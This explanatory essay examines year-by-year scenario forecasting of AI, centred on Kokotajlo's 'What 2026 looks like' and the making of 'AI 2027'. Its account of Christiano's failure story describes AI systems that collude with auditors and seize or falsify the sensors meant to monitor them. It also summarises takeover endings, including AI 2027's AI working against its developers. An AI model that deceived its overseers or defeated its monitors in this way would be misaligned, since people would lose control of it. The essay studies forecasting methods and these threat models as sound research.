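# Forecasting AI progress by writing the most likely story year by year

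## What is a year-by-year narrative, and where did the method come from?

A year-by-year narrative is a forecast written as a history of the future. Its author writes each year assuming that the earlier years happened as described. The best-known early example in artificial intelligence is *What 2026 looks like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo posted on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. It runs from 2022 to 2026, with a heading for each year. Kokotajlo meant to continue until the story reached some final outcome such as extinction or utopia, but he never finished the part for 2027.

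In the story's 2022, the big technology companies have moved past GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that set the standard when Kokotajlo was writing. Their new models learn from images and video as well as text, and people pay for chatbots that are fun but shallow. Excitement is very high in 2023, when the largest models have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. In 2024 nobody trains anything much bigger, and the excitement fades. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs, and political campaigns use models tuned to persuade. The milestone of 2025 is a system that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts do. Its builders put a large model inside a bigger program and train the whole system by trial and error. By 2026 the same technique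 has produced AI assistants that do useful paid work, and investment in chip factories is heavy, but world economic growth has not sped up. The internet has split into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Chatbots talk fluently about their own pains and pleasures, because users find a flat denial boring.

Kokotajlo claimed only that he knew of no other story that was equally detailed and clearly more plausible. He expected real events to depart from his version quickly.

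### How people usually stated AI forecasts

In 2021, most serious discussion of AI's future was far more abstract. Forecasters estimated the chance of an event by a given year, or argued about when economic growth would accelerate. Kokotajlo's examples of the usual vocabulary were the acceleration of gross domestic product (GDP), the time until transformative AI becomes affordable, and "unipolar" against "multipolar" takeoff. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is unipolar if it leaves one superpower in charge and multipolar if it leaves several.

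People also called takeoffs slow or fast. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, combined the two pairs of labels in a grid at the start of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) to show which boxes his stories belonged in. A grid like this is useful for sorting stories, but two people can agree on "slow and multipolar" and still picture very different worlds five years out.

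Arguments about the method often use a few terms from probability. A probability distribution divides 100 percent of a person's belief among the possible answers to a question. Suppose a forecaster estimates when an AI will first win a certain mathematics prize, and gives 10 percent to 2027, 30 percent to 2028, 15 percent to 2029, 20 percent to 2030, and the remaining 25 percent to "later or never". The mode is the single most probable answer, here 2028. The median is the point with half the probability on each side. It falls a year later than the mode, in 2029, because her probabilities add up to 40 percent through 2028 and 55 percent through 2029.

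People in the field use "AI timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date when some stated level of AI arrives. Kokotajlo later recalled that the median of his own timeline was about 2029 when he wrote the story. He also applied the word "median" to the story itself, in the title of the copy he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum a day later, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. It is much less clear that five years of events can have a median, in the sense just given, than that a date can.

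Conditioning means taking earlier events as given when judging what comes next. Say the forecaster sees an even chance that chipmakers open many new factories in 2023. She thinks a chip shortage is 70 percent likely to ease in 2024 if they do, and 10 percent likely if they don't. If she conditions on the factories opening, her answer for 2024 is 70 percent. Without conditioning, she averages the two cases and gets 40 percent.

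The joint probability is the chance that several claims are all true. For the claim that the factories open and the shortage then eases, it is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent. The same rule covers a story of any length. With the vertical bar read as "given", the first three years of Kokotajlo's story have the joint probability

P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × P(2024 | 2022 and 2023),

and each later year adds another factor. An author at work on 2024 is looking only at the last factor, and asks what would probably happen next in the world already on the page. A reader who wants to know whether the whole story will come true needs the product, which is smaller than any single factor unless the others are certain. Much of the dispute over the method comes from people having different parts of this formula in mind.

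Last, a scenario is a description of events that could happen, with or without a probability attached. A shipping firm that works out what it would do if a major canal closed for a year is using a scenario, even if it thinks the closure is unlikely. Kokotajlo's story is also a scenario, but it has dates, and he offered it as his most realistic guess.

### AI Impacts' Vignettes Project

The story began as a workshop exercise. AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast the future of AI, was collecting "vignettes", which are short, concrete, plausible future histories of AI and its effects on society. Kokotajlo (2021) announced the workshop on 15 June 2021 in *Vignettes workshop*. He thanked John Salvatier for the idea, and also thanked the people who had joined a trial "Vignettes Day" some months before.

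Katja Grace and Kokotajlo ran the workshop on 25 and 26 June in an online meeting space belonging to LessWrong. People could come on the Friday or the Saturday, depending on whether they considered it work or play. The plan was for participants to write a future history, read other people's, criticise the implausible parts, then revise and repeat. The organisers suggested that a critic might ask, for example, whether the US government would do something at that point in the story, or why and how twenty nations had promised one another not to build a certain kind of AI. Participants didn't need literary skill or realistic views to start with, and they could skip the writing if they preferred to criticise. The LessWrong version of the announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, linked to a random future generator for anyone who was stuck.

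The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that employed Kokotajlo at the time, funded his part. He wrote that the Center wanted a collection of such stories for its strategy discussions, and it still lists his *What 2026 looks like* among its research.

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (October 2021) describes the procedure. A participant drafts a vignette, asks for comments on its realism, revises it, and repeats the process "until realism critiques subside". Most of the purposes listed on the page involve testing abstract views against concrete cases.

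Under this procedure, a draft is finished when its critics run out of objections, which can happen because the story is sound, because they share the author's assumptions, or because they are tired. Nobody has to estimate how likely the story is. AI Impacts also said it chose its scenarios with "no particular systematic method". It wanted to fill out the range of plausible futures, so the collection isn't a representative sample of them, and the share of vignettes that end badly can't be used to estimate how likely a bad outcome is. The collection, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), also includes mainstream entertainment. Its recommendation ratings combine realism, ease of reading and how well a piece evokes some useful intuition, and AI Impacts called them very rough and probably inconsistent.

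Kokotajlo used the workshop's format, but while the project allowed any future that survived criticism, he tried to describe the one that seemed most realistic to him. His post appeared six weeks after the workshop.

Kokotajlo has given two accounts of when the first workshop took place. The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed him for jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* after the release of *AI 2027*, a longer scenario that he wrote with several colleagues and published in April 2025. He first told her that AI Impacts had held a vignettes workshop in 2019, when he had just started working there, and that the 2021 post came two years later. He then corrected himself, saying that the post must have started at the workshop and that his memory was "pretty rusty".

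The documents from the time are more reliable. A page from June 2021 describes the trial day as only "months ago", which suggests late 2020 or early 2021. In October 2021 AI Impacts counted two small workshops, and it still counted two when it updated the *AI Vignettes Project* page in August 2022. The trial day and the June event would account for both, and none of these pages mentions a workshop in 2019. He most likely confused the year he joined AI Impacts with the year of the workshop.

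### Timelines and days in the life

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that some workshop participants, including him, wrote a timeline that started in the present and attached dates to events. Many others wrote fiction about a day in an invented character's life. He gave the made-up example of a woman in 2035 talking to her AI husband.

The person who gave this account had just admitted to remembering the event poorly, but it is easy to believe given the instructions. The organisers had asked for "plausible future histories" without setting a starting year or requiring dates. A short vignette that one reader left under the LessWrong announcement fits neither of Kokotajlo's two descriptions. In it, AI becomes good at producing virulent ideologies, research institutions fill up with ideologues, small civil wars break out, the skill of making good chips decays, and people slowly develop a kind of immunity.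 The vignette has no characters or dates, and the recovery takes "many years".

The form of a forecast determines what a critic can challenge. An author can describe a day in 2035 vividly and consistently without working out how the world got there, leaving out awkward steps such as who paid for the technology and what the government did about it. An undated chronicle includes those steps, but its author can adjust the time between them as needed. Dates let a critic object that a step happens too fast. For example, one early reader of *What 2026 looks like* doubted that a new cultural stereotype about chatbot users could form within about a year.

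Kokotajlo distinguished forecasts from fiction by the author's purpose. He told Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would actually happen. Shahar Avin made a similar complaint about fiction in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of tools for thinking about the subject. Avin observed that fictional narratives have long dominated thinking about AI futures, that they vary greatly in realism, and that the need to entertain is a persistent problem with them. But purpose is a weak test on its own, because an author who sincerely tries to predict can still be swayed by a good plot, and readers can check his dates and numbers but not his intentions.

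### The failure stories of Christiano and Critch

People were already writing concrete stories about AI before the summer of 2021. Kokotajlo's post said that people had found the "tales of doom" by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, helpful, and that they were quite close to what Kokotajlo himself wanted. Christiano had published one of them, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), that spring. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. "Outer" alignment is the part of that problem concerned with whether a system that scores well on the goal people set in training does what they hoped for.

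In Christiano's story, automated systems take over factories, investment, and weapons design. The work soon becomes too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the systems by results. When a system cheats, say by colluding with an auditor, people add more sensors and audits, and they penalise any fraud they discover later. This works for a long time. But other machines build and maintain the sensors, and all these systems have learned to make sure that no sensor reports trouble. In the end the systems seize or destroy the sensors and replace the data with good news, and by then people are dead or have lost all control.

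Critch had published his post on 31 March, and Christiano wrote that it had reminded him to post his own story, which he thought similar in many ways. Critch's main story is about a "production web" of companies. Firms adopt software that automates management, those that hold back fall behind, and the automated firms come to trade mostly with one another. Goods get very cheap, regulators lose track, and eventually the firms use up the farmland, water, and oxygen that people need. Critch then retells the story with different steps but the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports, until countries with looser rules draw the business away. Critch argued that competitive pressure drives the process no matter who carries out each step, and he asked readers not to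 focus on how fast the technology takes off.

Neither Christiano nor Critch was trying to write the most likely future, and Christiano said so outright. In his story, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He guessed that the story sat around the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those counts. He was exploring how things might go if alignment turned out to be hard. Critch treated the details as interchangeable, so a reader who finds the banks in his story implausible can switch to the version with different banks without losing any of the argument. Details matter more in a year-by-year narrative, because a change to 2023 can alter what is likely in 2024. The difference is one of degree, since Kokotajlo also based his story on general trends and later described the events as flesh on those bones.

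He wrote that Christiano's stories gave no dates or durations and hardly any numbers. That is nearly true of the story above, in which Christiano never says what year the factories automate or how long the sensors hold up. In the commentary after the story, though, Christiano guessed that the passage from a "kind-of-weird world" to the singularity, the point at which technological change runs away from human control, would take somewhere between 3 and 30 years. He said that the story was centred on a 3-year version, which felt a bit fast to him. He also thought that a much faster takeoff would make the story much scarier and a much slower one would make it far less so, mainly because people would have more time to solve the problems. So by Christiano's own account, how worrying the story should be depends a good deal on the missing durations.

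Kokotajlo's post quotes an even stricter request from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who wanted someone to write down world GDP for every year up to an intelligence explosion and describe the world in each of those years. Shlegeris said he could not write even one consistent path like this, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff. *What 2026 looks like* partly meets this request. It dates every development and gives some hard figures, such as about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations for the largest training run up to 2024. Its only remarks on GDP are that any effect of AI is too small to detect in 2024 and that growth has still not accelerated in 2026.

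## How was the 2021 story written, step by step?

At the top of *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo gave the procedure in a few words. With the working details he mentions elsewhere in the post, it looks like this:

1. Start from the world as it stands in the summer of 2021.
2. Write a detailed account of the next year.
3. For each passage, ask what would really happen in that situation. If an equally detailed and clearly more plausible version comes to mind, use it. Otherwise keep the passage and move on.
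4. Treat the finished year as fact, and go back to step 2 for the following year.
5. Stop when the story reaches some final outcome, such as extinction or utopia.

Kokotajlo stated the comparison in step 3 as a test for the whole story, but his account of the writing suggests that he also used it on single passages. At "numerous points" a passage seemed implausible to him, but he couldn't think of anything more plausible at the moment and decided he had to go on. Some passages he doubted therefore stayed in the story. He wrote that the constant questioning had made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future".

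Without the requirement of equal detail, the writer would keep replacing specific claims with vaguer ones until nothing specific remained, because vaguer claims are more plausible. For example, "the chip shortage eases at some point" is more plausible than "the chip shortage eases in 2024". The word "clearly" means that a slightly better alternative doesn't replace what is already written. The test also sets no minimum probability. A writer who required, say, a 50 percent chance couldn't write a detailed account of a whole year, because any such account is improbable.

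The test's weakness is that it depends on what the author happens to think of. A tired or badly informed writer will pass a draft that someone else would reject. Kokotajlo applied the same comparative standard to his critics, asking anyone who took the story's errors as evidence against his judgement to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

Kokotajlo found material for each new year by looking at the technology that already existed and asking what the obvious next step was, as he told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*. Once a model predicts text well, developers can retrain it to write text, which gives them chatbots. Next they can train it to write long notes to itself while it works on an answer, and then set several copies to work together and check one another. He called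 such a team of models a "bureaucracy".

He gave this account five years later, when he knew what developers had built, and it is a bit tidier than the story. In the story, the first bureaucracies appear in 2022. The notes appear only in 2024, as something certain bureaucracies produce, and they don't work well. Asking for the next step probably gave him the right ingredients, while their order came from somewhere else.

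### Model size, spending and hype from 2022 to 2026

One thread of the story shows the effect of conditioning most clearly. The models of 2022 are about as large as GPT-3 but better, because companies use better data and fine-tune the models, which means training them further for a particular job such as conversation. People pay to talk to the chatbots. Developers also build the first bureaucracies, for example one that is told to buy a USB stick, compares a few offers, and makes the purchase. These aren't very useful yet, but they look promising, and the hype builds.

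In 2023, companies have paying customers and an excited public, so they can justify much larger investments. The half-trillion-parameter models take a year to train and use a significant fraction of the chips that Nvidia and its competitors make. Revenue covers the training costs within about a year. Venture capital flows into start-ups whose products mostly don't work. By the end of the year, companies are struggling to scale further, and people expect AI assistants very soon.

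Both conditions carry over into 2024. Companies stop training bigger models and spend their money on fine-tuning the ones they have and distilling them, which means training smaller models to imitate them. Some of the products that failed in 2023 now work, but the assistants still haven't arrived, and most people who enjoy chatbots already use one. The hype fades. The chip shortage eases because the industry has had time to build new factories, even though demand is as high as before.

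Companies in 2025 therefore have capable models, and they now compete by letting models work longer before answering, inside better-designed bureaucracies, instead of by making them larger. One result is the system that plays Diplomacy. In 2026 they apply the same technique to paid work. Assistants finally arrive, hype and investment return, and demand for chips exceeds what the new factories can supply, causing a second chip shortage.

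Changing one year of the story would disrupt the later ones. If the products of 2023 had worked, the public would have had less reason to be disappointed in 2024, revenue would have kept growing, and companies would have had a motive to pay for bigger models. Kokotajlo would then have needed another reason for the pause in model size. Without the pause, it is less clear why researchers in 2025 would turn to running models for longer.

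The story skips over one increase in model size. The largest models of 2023 have half a trillion parameters, and 2024 brings nothing "substantially bigger", yet in 2025 the models are "trillions of parameters big already", which makes them at least four times as large.

Kokotajlo also added events to earlier years while writing later ones. In his account of 2024, he writes that the first major use of AI persuasion was to reduce vaccine hesitancy in 2022, but his account of 2022 doesn't mention it. Taking a year as given meant that he couldn't contradict it, but he could still add events that explained later ones.

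### The trends behind the events

For computing costs, Kokotajlo relied on Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published a forecast of when transformative AI would become affordable. How much a company gets out of a training run depends on how much it spends, how much computing a dollar buys, and how efficiently its algorithms use that computing. In the story's 2025, training a giant model takes a tenth of the computing it took in 2020, and computing costs a tenth as much. The two savings multiply, so a training run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million.

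Kokotajlo said he was "basically just using" Cotra's forecast for both savings, with adjustments. He thought his version had costs falling and algorithms improving about 50 percent faster in the near term than hers. He also thought companies would be willing to spend a bit less than she expected.

The first adjustment cuts the price by more than three quarters, if "50 percent faster" means that he fitted into five years the progress that Cotra expected in seven and a half. At her pace, each saving would have reached a factor of about 4.6 by 2025 instead of 10, and the billion-dollar run would cost about 46 million dollars instead of 10 million.

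These figures might explain the missing growth in model size. A hundredfold saving over five years, at a steady rate, is about 2.5-fold a year, or a little over sixfold from 2023 to 2025. Companies could therefore train considerably larger models in 2025 on their 2023 budgets. But they could also have trained somewhat larger ones in 2024, and in the story they choose not to. Kokotajlo told Collier that "trillions of parameters" came from extrapolating the growth in model size he had seen in Cotra's work. Perhaps he took the size for 2025 from that trend and the pause in 2024 from his reasoning about money and chips, and never reconciled the two.

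The story has few discontinuities, or sudden departures from trend, mainly because Kokotajlo built it from trends. He never stated a rule against them. He ended his account of propaganda by calling its effects "natural extensions of trends" that had been under way for years. When an early reader doubted that the internet could split into separate territories so soon, he answered that China's internet was already separate and that right-wing Americans were already building their own media. He conceded that he had probably been too bold about how fast a complete right-wing internet would appear. Years later he described the story as an attempt to predict AI progress that was fairly "business-as-usual", along with its effects on society.

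He departed from a trend when he saw a reason to. Models had been growing quickly up to 2021, but in his story that growth pauses in 2024 because of high costs, scarce chips, and disappointing products. His plan for the years after 2026 contained far bigger breaks from trend.

The procedure also tends to leave out surprises, even if nobody intends it to. If a war over Taiwan has a 5 percent chance of starting in any given year, an author who asks each year what would most plausibly happen will leave it out five times in a row, even though the chance that it starts within those five years is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. With a few more unlikely events, the chance that at least one happens in that period passes 50 percent, but the story still contains none. A story without surprises is therefore weak evidence that its author expects none.

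### Forwards or backwards

Kokotajlo started in the present because reality moves from past to future. Most authors, he wrote, instead begin with an idea of how a story will end and arrange the events to get there.

Suppose a serious AI accident has a 10 percent chance of happening in 2024. If it happens, governments are 50 percent likely to ban large training runs in 2025, and if it doesn't, they are only 1 percent likely to. An author working forwards writes a 2024 without an accident and then a 2025 without a ban. An author who has already decided to end with a ban will sensibly include an accident, because about 85 percent of the futures with a ban also have one. Each step of the second story seems natural, but a ban has only about a 6 percent chance of happening, and a reader can't tell that from how coherent the story is.

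Both authors reasoned correctly. The first asked what would probably happen, and the second asked how a particular outcome would come about. The second story misleads only if readers take it as a prediction of what will probably happen.

Some planners ask the second question on purpose. John Robinson, who worked on energy policy in Canada, named the method "energy backcasting" in 1982 and credited Amory Lovins, who had used a "backwards-looking analysis" for energy planning in the 1970s. A planner who uses backcasting describes a desirable future and works back to the present to find out whether that future is physically feasible and what it would take to reach it. For example, someone who wants a country to stop burning coal by 2060 might work out when the last plant has to close, when its replacement has to open, and when construction has to begin, and the plan fails if that last date has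 already passed.

The Cynefin Co, a consultancy, quotes Robinson as saying that backcasting is concerned with "how desirable futures can be obtained" and is "explicitly normative". He wasn't claiming that the chosen future was likely. Kokotajlo's complaint about stories written backwards therefore doesn't apply to backcasting, because everybody involved knows that the planner chose the ending and why.

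The two methods also suit different periods. In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed backcasting for changes over 20 to 100 years, mainly in national problems of environment and development. An author who worked forwards over such a period would have to make dozens of guesses, each depending on earlier ones, and would have almost no basis for the later ones. Over five years there are fewer guesses, and the first ones concern technology that people are already building. The case for writing forwards is therefore strongest over short periods, provided that the author hasn't already settled on an ending.

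### The unfinished chapter for 2027

*What 2026 looks like* stops before the story reaches an ending. In a comment under it, written after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Kokotajlo explained that an AI takeover seemed about to happen by the end of the story's 2026, so his unfinished draft for 2027 contained one. AI takeoff also began in that draft, and he thought the story would probably have reached the singularity in about 2028 or 2029. He had stopped because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about, and he wanted to publish the rest first.

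His median AI timeline was about 2029, so the plot headed roughly where he already expected the world to go. He presented the takeover as something he arrived at as the story developed, but in the same comment he wrote that the trends and models he had used as the story's skeleton predicted this outcome.

These two statements are compatible. An author can leave the ending open and still be nearly certain to reach a particular one, because he uses the beliefs behind his timeline to decide what happens next. Writing the story might have exposed conflicts among those beliefs, and he reported none. But the story can't count as separate evidence that 2029 is about right. A reader who thinks the date is much too early should expect to find some step in the story, or in its planned continuation, that happens too fast.

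There is slight evidence that Kokotajlo wasn't steering the story towards a date. His median was 2029, but the takeover in his story came in 2027, and an author who wanted to illustrate that median would probably have put the takeover closer to it. The two dates might refer to different events, though, since he didn't say in the comment what level of AI his median was for. A story made of likely steps may also run early because it leaves out recessions, wars and failed projects, which are each improbable but together delay things quite a lot.

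The stopping rule also limited how the story could end. Kokotajlo could choose when a dramatic outcome came and what kind it was, but he couldn't finish the story without one. If the world in the story was still much like today's, the rule called for him to keep writing.

He believed many readers who expected AI to take another 20 years or more had found the story roughly right but missed what it implied. He invited them to name an ability AI would need to take over, or to speed up AI research, that the systems in the story's 2026 didn't already have in a weak but fast-improving form.

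One reader who replied expected human-level AI in the mid-2030s and the larger effects in the 2050s or 2060s. Kokotajlo asked whether he disagreed with anything else, ideally about what would happen by 2026. The reader still objected only to what came later. He thought the escalation was too fast, and he doubted that tiny machines could copy themselves quickly enough to surround the sun with solar collectors within eight years. This is only one exchange, but the reader found no fault with the published years. He disagreed with Kokotajlo's views about takeoff, which those years only hint at.

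### The time it took, and the edits afterwards

In his interview with jasmi.news, Kokotajlo guessed that after a few hours of writing at the workshop, he spent about two months working half time to finish the post. Only six weeks passed between the workshop and publication, or three weeks of full-time work at that rate, so he either began earlier or guessed a little high. He thanked the people at the workshop, AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk for their help, along with others who read drafts at various stages.

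A day after publishing the post, he learned that the Chinese chatbot market was already worth 420 million dollars a year and had 10 million active users. He also found an article with an estimate of about 2 billion dollars for the world market and a growth forecast of around 30 percent a year. He added these figures to his account of 2022 in a bracketed note and predicted faster growth. His procedure strictly called for more than a note, because the revenue and hype of 2023 depend on the market of 2022, and a large error about that market could change every later year. His accounts of the later years contain no corresponding notes.

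Katja Grace objected to Kokotajlo's claim that most of America in 2024 gets its news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. She pointed out that many people over 40 use television, radio and print. He left the sentence as it was and added her objection next to it. He expected social media to matter more by 2024, but he didn't know whether it would account for more than half.

The most important edit followed a comment by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah posted a draft summary for the newsletter, describing the story as qualitative, with no forecasts of quantities such as world GDP or the computing used in the most expensive training run. Shah didn't mean this as a criticism, but Kokotajlo was annoyed with himself because he had intended the story to be more quantitative. He had thought readers would infer from phrases like "trillions of parameters"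 how much computing he had in mind. He offered to track any other quantities Shah suggested, and added something about world output and training compute to the post.

The estimate that the largest training run up to 2024 uses about 5 × 10^25 operations almost certainly comes from this edit, since the story contains no other such figure. The newsletter issue that linked to the story came out on 13 August 2021, so Kokotajlo probably made the change within a week of publishing the story. The remarks about GDP are probably additions too, since another early reader had to ask what economic growth looked like in this world. Kokotajlo answered that nothing interesting had happened to it so far.

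Kokotajlo labelled his notes on chatbots and news sources as edits, but he didn't label the compute figure, so a reader today would assume he worked it out while writing the 2024 section. But he added it after writing 2025 and 2026, to put a number on model sizes he had chosen earlier. The figure is still a forecast from August 2021, and nothing later in the story depends on it. Shlegeris had asked for hard numbers first and then a description of the world to fit them, whereas Kokotajlo added some of the numbers after describing the world.

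Kokotajlo kept the slowdown in model size, although one reader's forecast implied that it was badly wrong. This reader had spent half an hour writing a rival list of events for the same five years. On that list, models reach about 10 trillion parameters in 2023, 20 times the size of the largest models in Kokotajlo's 2023. Many abilities become reliable enough to be useful at that size. Kokotajlo replied that the list was exactly what he had hoped to inspire. He thought models probably wouldn't grow that fast, "but maybe".

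## How has the procedure changed since 2021?

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 story himself and showed drafts to others for comment. Later authors still write one period at a time, but they involve other people much earlier, as co-authors and as players in war games. Some now also use the method to test policies.

### A workshop in 2024

In March 2024, the forecaster Eli Lifland and Charlie Griffin held a workshop that *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024) describes as "in the vein of" Kokotajlo's story. In the first session, participants wrote scenarios in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task. They then reviewed one another's scenarios in groups of three, and discussed and revised them in a third session.

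The organisers asked each reviewer to assume that someone else's story had come true up to a given stage and, on that basis, to give a median date for superintelligence, the chance that AI would disempower humanity, and the chance of a good future.

Suppose a reviewer's median forecast for superintelligence is 2040, and the story she is reading reaches it in 2029. She says her median would stay at about 2040 if the first two stages happened, but would drop to 2031 after the third, in which AI does most of the programming at AI companies. She and the author nearly agree about what such systems would lead to, so they should discuss whether companies will have them that soon. If her median had stayed at 2040 after the third stage, they should discuss what automated programming leads to. In 2021, Kokotajlo tried to find the same kind of dividing point by asking a sceptical commenter which predictions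 for the years before 2026 he disagreed with. The workshop put the question to every reviewer and asked for a numerical answer.

Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop was useful mostly because it made people do something they had been meaning to do anyway. He suspected that a somewhat different format, perhaps with much more writing and less discussion, could be substantially better.

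Six participants let the organisers publish their scenarios, three of them under their own names. One was Ajeya Cotra, whose cost forecasts Kokotajlo had used in 2021. A reader checked a comparison in her rough notes by calculating that 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for a month at half their peak speed, perform about 6.5 × 10^25 operations, which was close to an outside estimate for training Gemini Ultra, a large Google model. Few passages in the 2021 story were precise enough to check this way.

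Lifland and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, later ran a six-hour version for a student AI safety group. They removed the estimates about other people's stories and thought the exercise was better without them. Three estimates at each of five stages would come to 15 per story, which is a lot of work for estimates that nobody can score unless the story comes true. Participants instead forecast AI scores on seven benchmarks (standard tests) for 31 January 2025, though Lifland and Dean later thought about three would have been enough.

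### The making of *AI 2027*

Lifland was already working on a much longer story, which became *AI 2027*. In episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he told the host, Daniel Filan, that he had written the first version in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined in mid-2024. Dean worked part-time on computing and security. Lifland credited Kokotajlo with the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative.

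In the published story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. China steals one of its models, and OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest AI is working against them. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down, and the story has an ending for each choice. AI kills almost everyone in 2030 if they carry on, but if they slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and its AI turns out to be on people's side.

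*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure close to the one from 2021. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the draft that became the published scenario dated from December 2024. More than 100 people commented on it at the end of that month, and the team spent a couple of months dealing with their comments.

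Real events settled some of the forecasts before the story was published. The authors expected to predict the winner of the 2024 presidential election, but then realised they would publish after it. In an earlier draft, California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, passed. The bill never became law, and the published story has no meaningful regulation. These changes made the story more accurate without requiring foresight, so a fair test of the authors' predictions starts from the publication date.

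The team also published separate quantitative forecasts. They settled the numbers for computing power first, as Shlegeris had wanted. Dean's forecast was mostly finished early, and they copied its figures into the story. For the goals that an AI might develop, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they found most likely. Lifland recalled giving that hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

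The forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive and how fast it would then improve came later. Lifland told AXRP that moving the main events to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of milestones, such as the gap between automated programming and superintelligence. Otherwise, the two forecasts were mainly explanations of what the team already thought.

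Lifland and his colleagues knew that the procedure tends to leave out surprises and tried to allow for this, but Lifland thinks they probably still included too few "super crazy" events. He also saw a drawback to adding more, since critics could easily ridicule any one of them.

### War games and the second ending

While drafting *AI 2027*, the authors stopped to play war games when they reached the strangest part of 2027. In a war game, or tabletop exercise, each participant plays someone such as the American president or the head of an AI company, and decides what that person does as events unfold. About 25 of these exercises informed the scenario. The authors considered using the events of one game as the scenario, but decided to write their own and borrow ideas from the games.

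Kokotajlo's favourite idea from the games came from a player who suggested asking a very capable AI to design a lie detector that actually worked. In the game, this made a treaty between the United States and China easier to enforce, because each side could question the other's leaders every day about whether anyone was cheating. The president also used the machine to test his own people's loyalty. Some failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then.

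A lone author makes every character's decisions, and can easily let one of them miss an obvious move because the plot requires it. Players in the games look for such moves on behalf of their own side. In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo gave this as one reason the games are useful to the project, which produced *AI 2027*. But 25 games are a poor source of probabilities. The players aren't real presidents and have nothing at stake, and how often they start a coup depends on who they are and what the organisers told them.

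The authors wrote the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending to show how things could also go well. Lifland told AXRP that they had worried a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They also wanted to find the decisions that separated a good outcome from a bad one. For some time they tried to write a happy ending in which solving the alignment problem took much longer than two or three months, but they couldn't make the international politics of a longer delay seem realistic. In the published version, a few months are enough, and Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier there than it should expect to.

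### What the extra labour bought

Kokotajlo guessed that the 2021 post took him two months at half time, or about one month of full-time work. He told jasmi.news that *AI 2027* took five people working full-time for more than half a year, but later in the same conversation he said five people for a whole year. The first estimate comes to at least 30 months of work and the second to 60. Lifland's account fits the lower estimate better, since he counted only three full-time authors, and Larsen was there for only about the last nine months. By either estimate, *AI 2027* took at least 30 times as much work as the 2021 post.

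Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027*, including the final one, to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo maintained that the events in the story were still the team's best guess.

After *AI 2027* came out, a reader told Kokotajlo that it seemed much more ordinary than the 2021 story. Kokotajlo replied that this was mostly because the reader had learned a lot about AI since 2021. But he attributed about a third of the difference to the new scenario's greater caution, with its "sharp edges rounded off". It had gone through more scrutiny, it had several authors, and space was limited, so the team had deleted many subplots and ideas.

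Review by a hundred people fits badly with Lifland's wish for more surprises. Reviewers will catch many errors, but they will also object to odd events, and a tired team can most easily satisfy them by cutting those events. If the future is likely to contain several odd events, heavy review can make the whole story less accurate even as each page becomes more believable.

*AI 2027* took more work than Kokotajlo's 2021 post, but it also tackled a harder problem. It describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part extends existing trends in computing, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and small errors in the assumed speed grow quickly. Kokotajlo considered *AI 2027* more speculative than his 2021 post was when he wrote it.

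### Did the authors reason backwards?

Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027*, which has the same title, said the scenario read like "a backwards rationalisation for how a singularity could happen". The reviewer expected very good programming agents soon and thought AI could match the best human programmers at any time from 2027 to 2035. But to the reviewer, the story seemed to depend on several generous assumptions that all favoured the same outcome.

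For example, the forecast assumed that an AI of this kind would make AI research five times faster. The reviewer estimated that it would be between 20 percent and three times faster. Researchers already have more ideas than computing power to test them, so even if a program takes an hour to write instead of a day, the experiment still has to wait for chips. The reviewer also doubted that American leaders would be "jubilant" about an approaching victory over China, since great powers know how dangerous it is to upset a nuclear balance.

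*AI 2027* says that its authors weren't trying to reach any particular ending. Readers have only their word for this, though discarding a draft and pausing for war games are what one would expect from people who didn't yet know what came next. Still, after finishing the first draft, they wrote the next one knowing where the story was likely to go.

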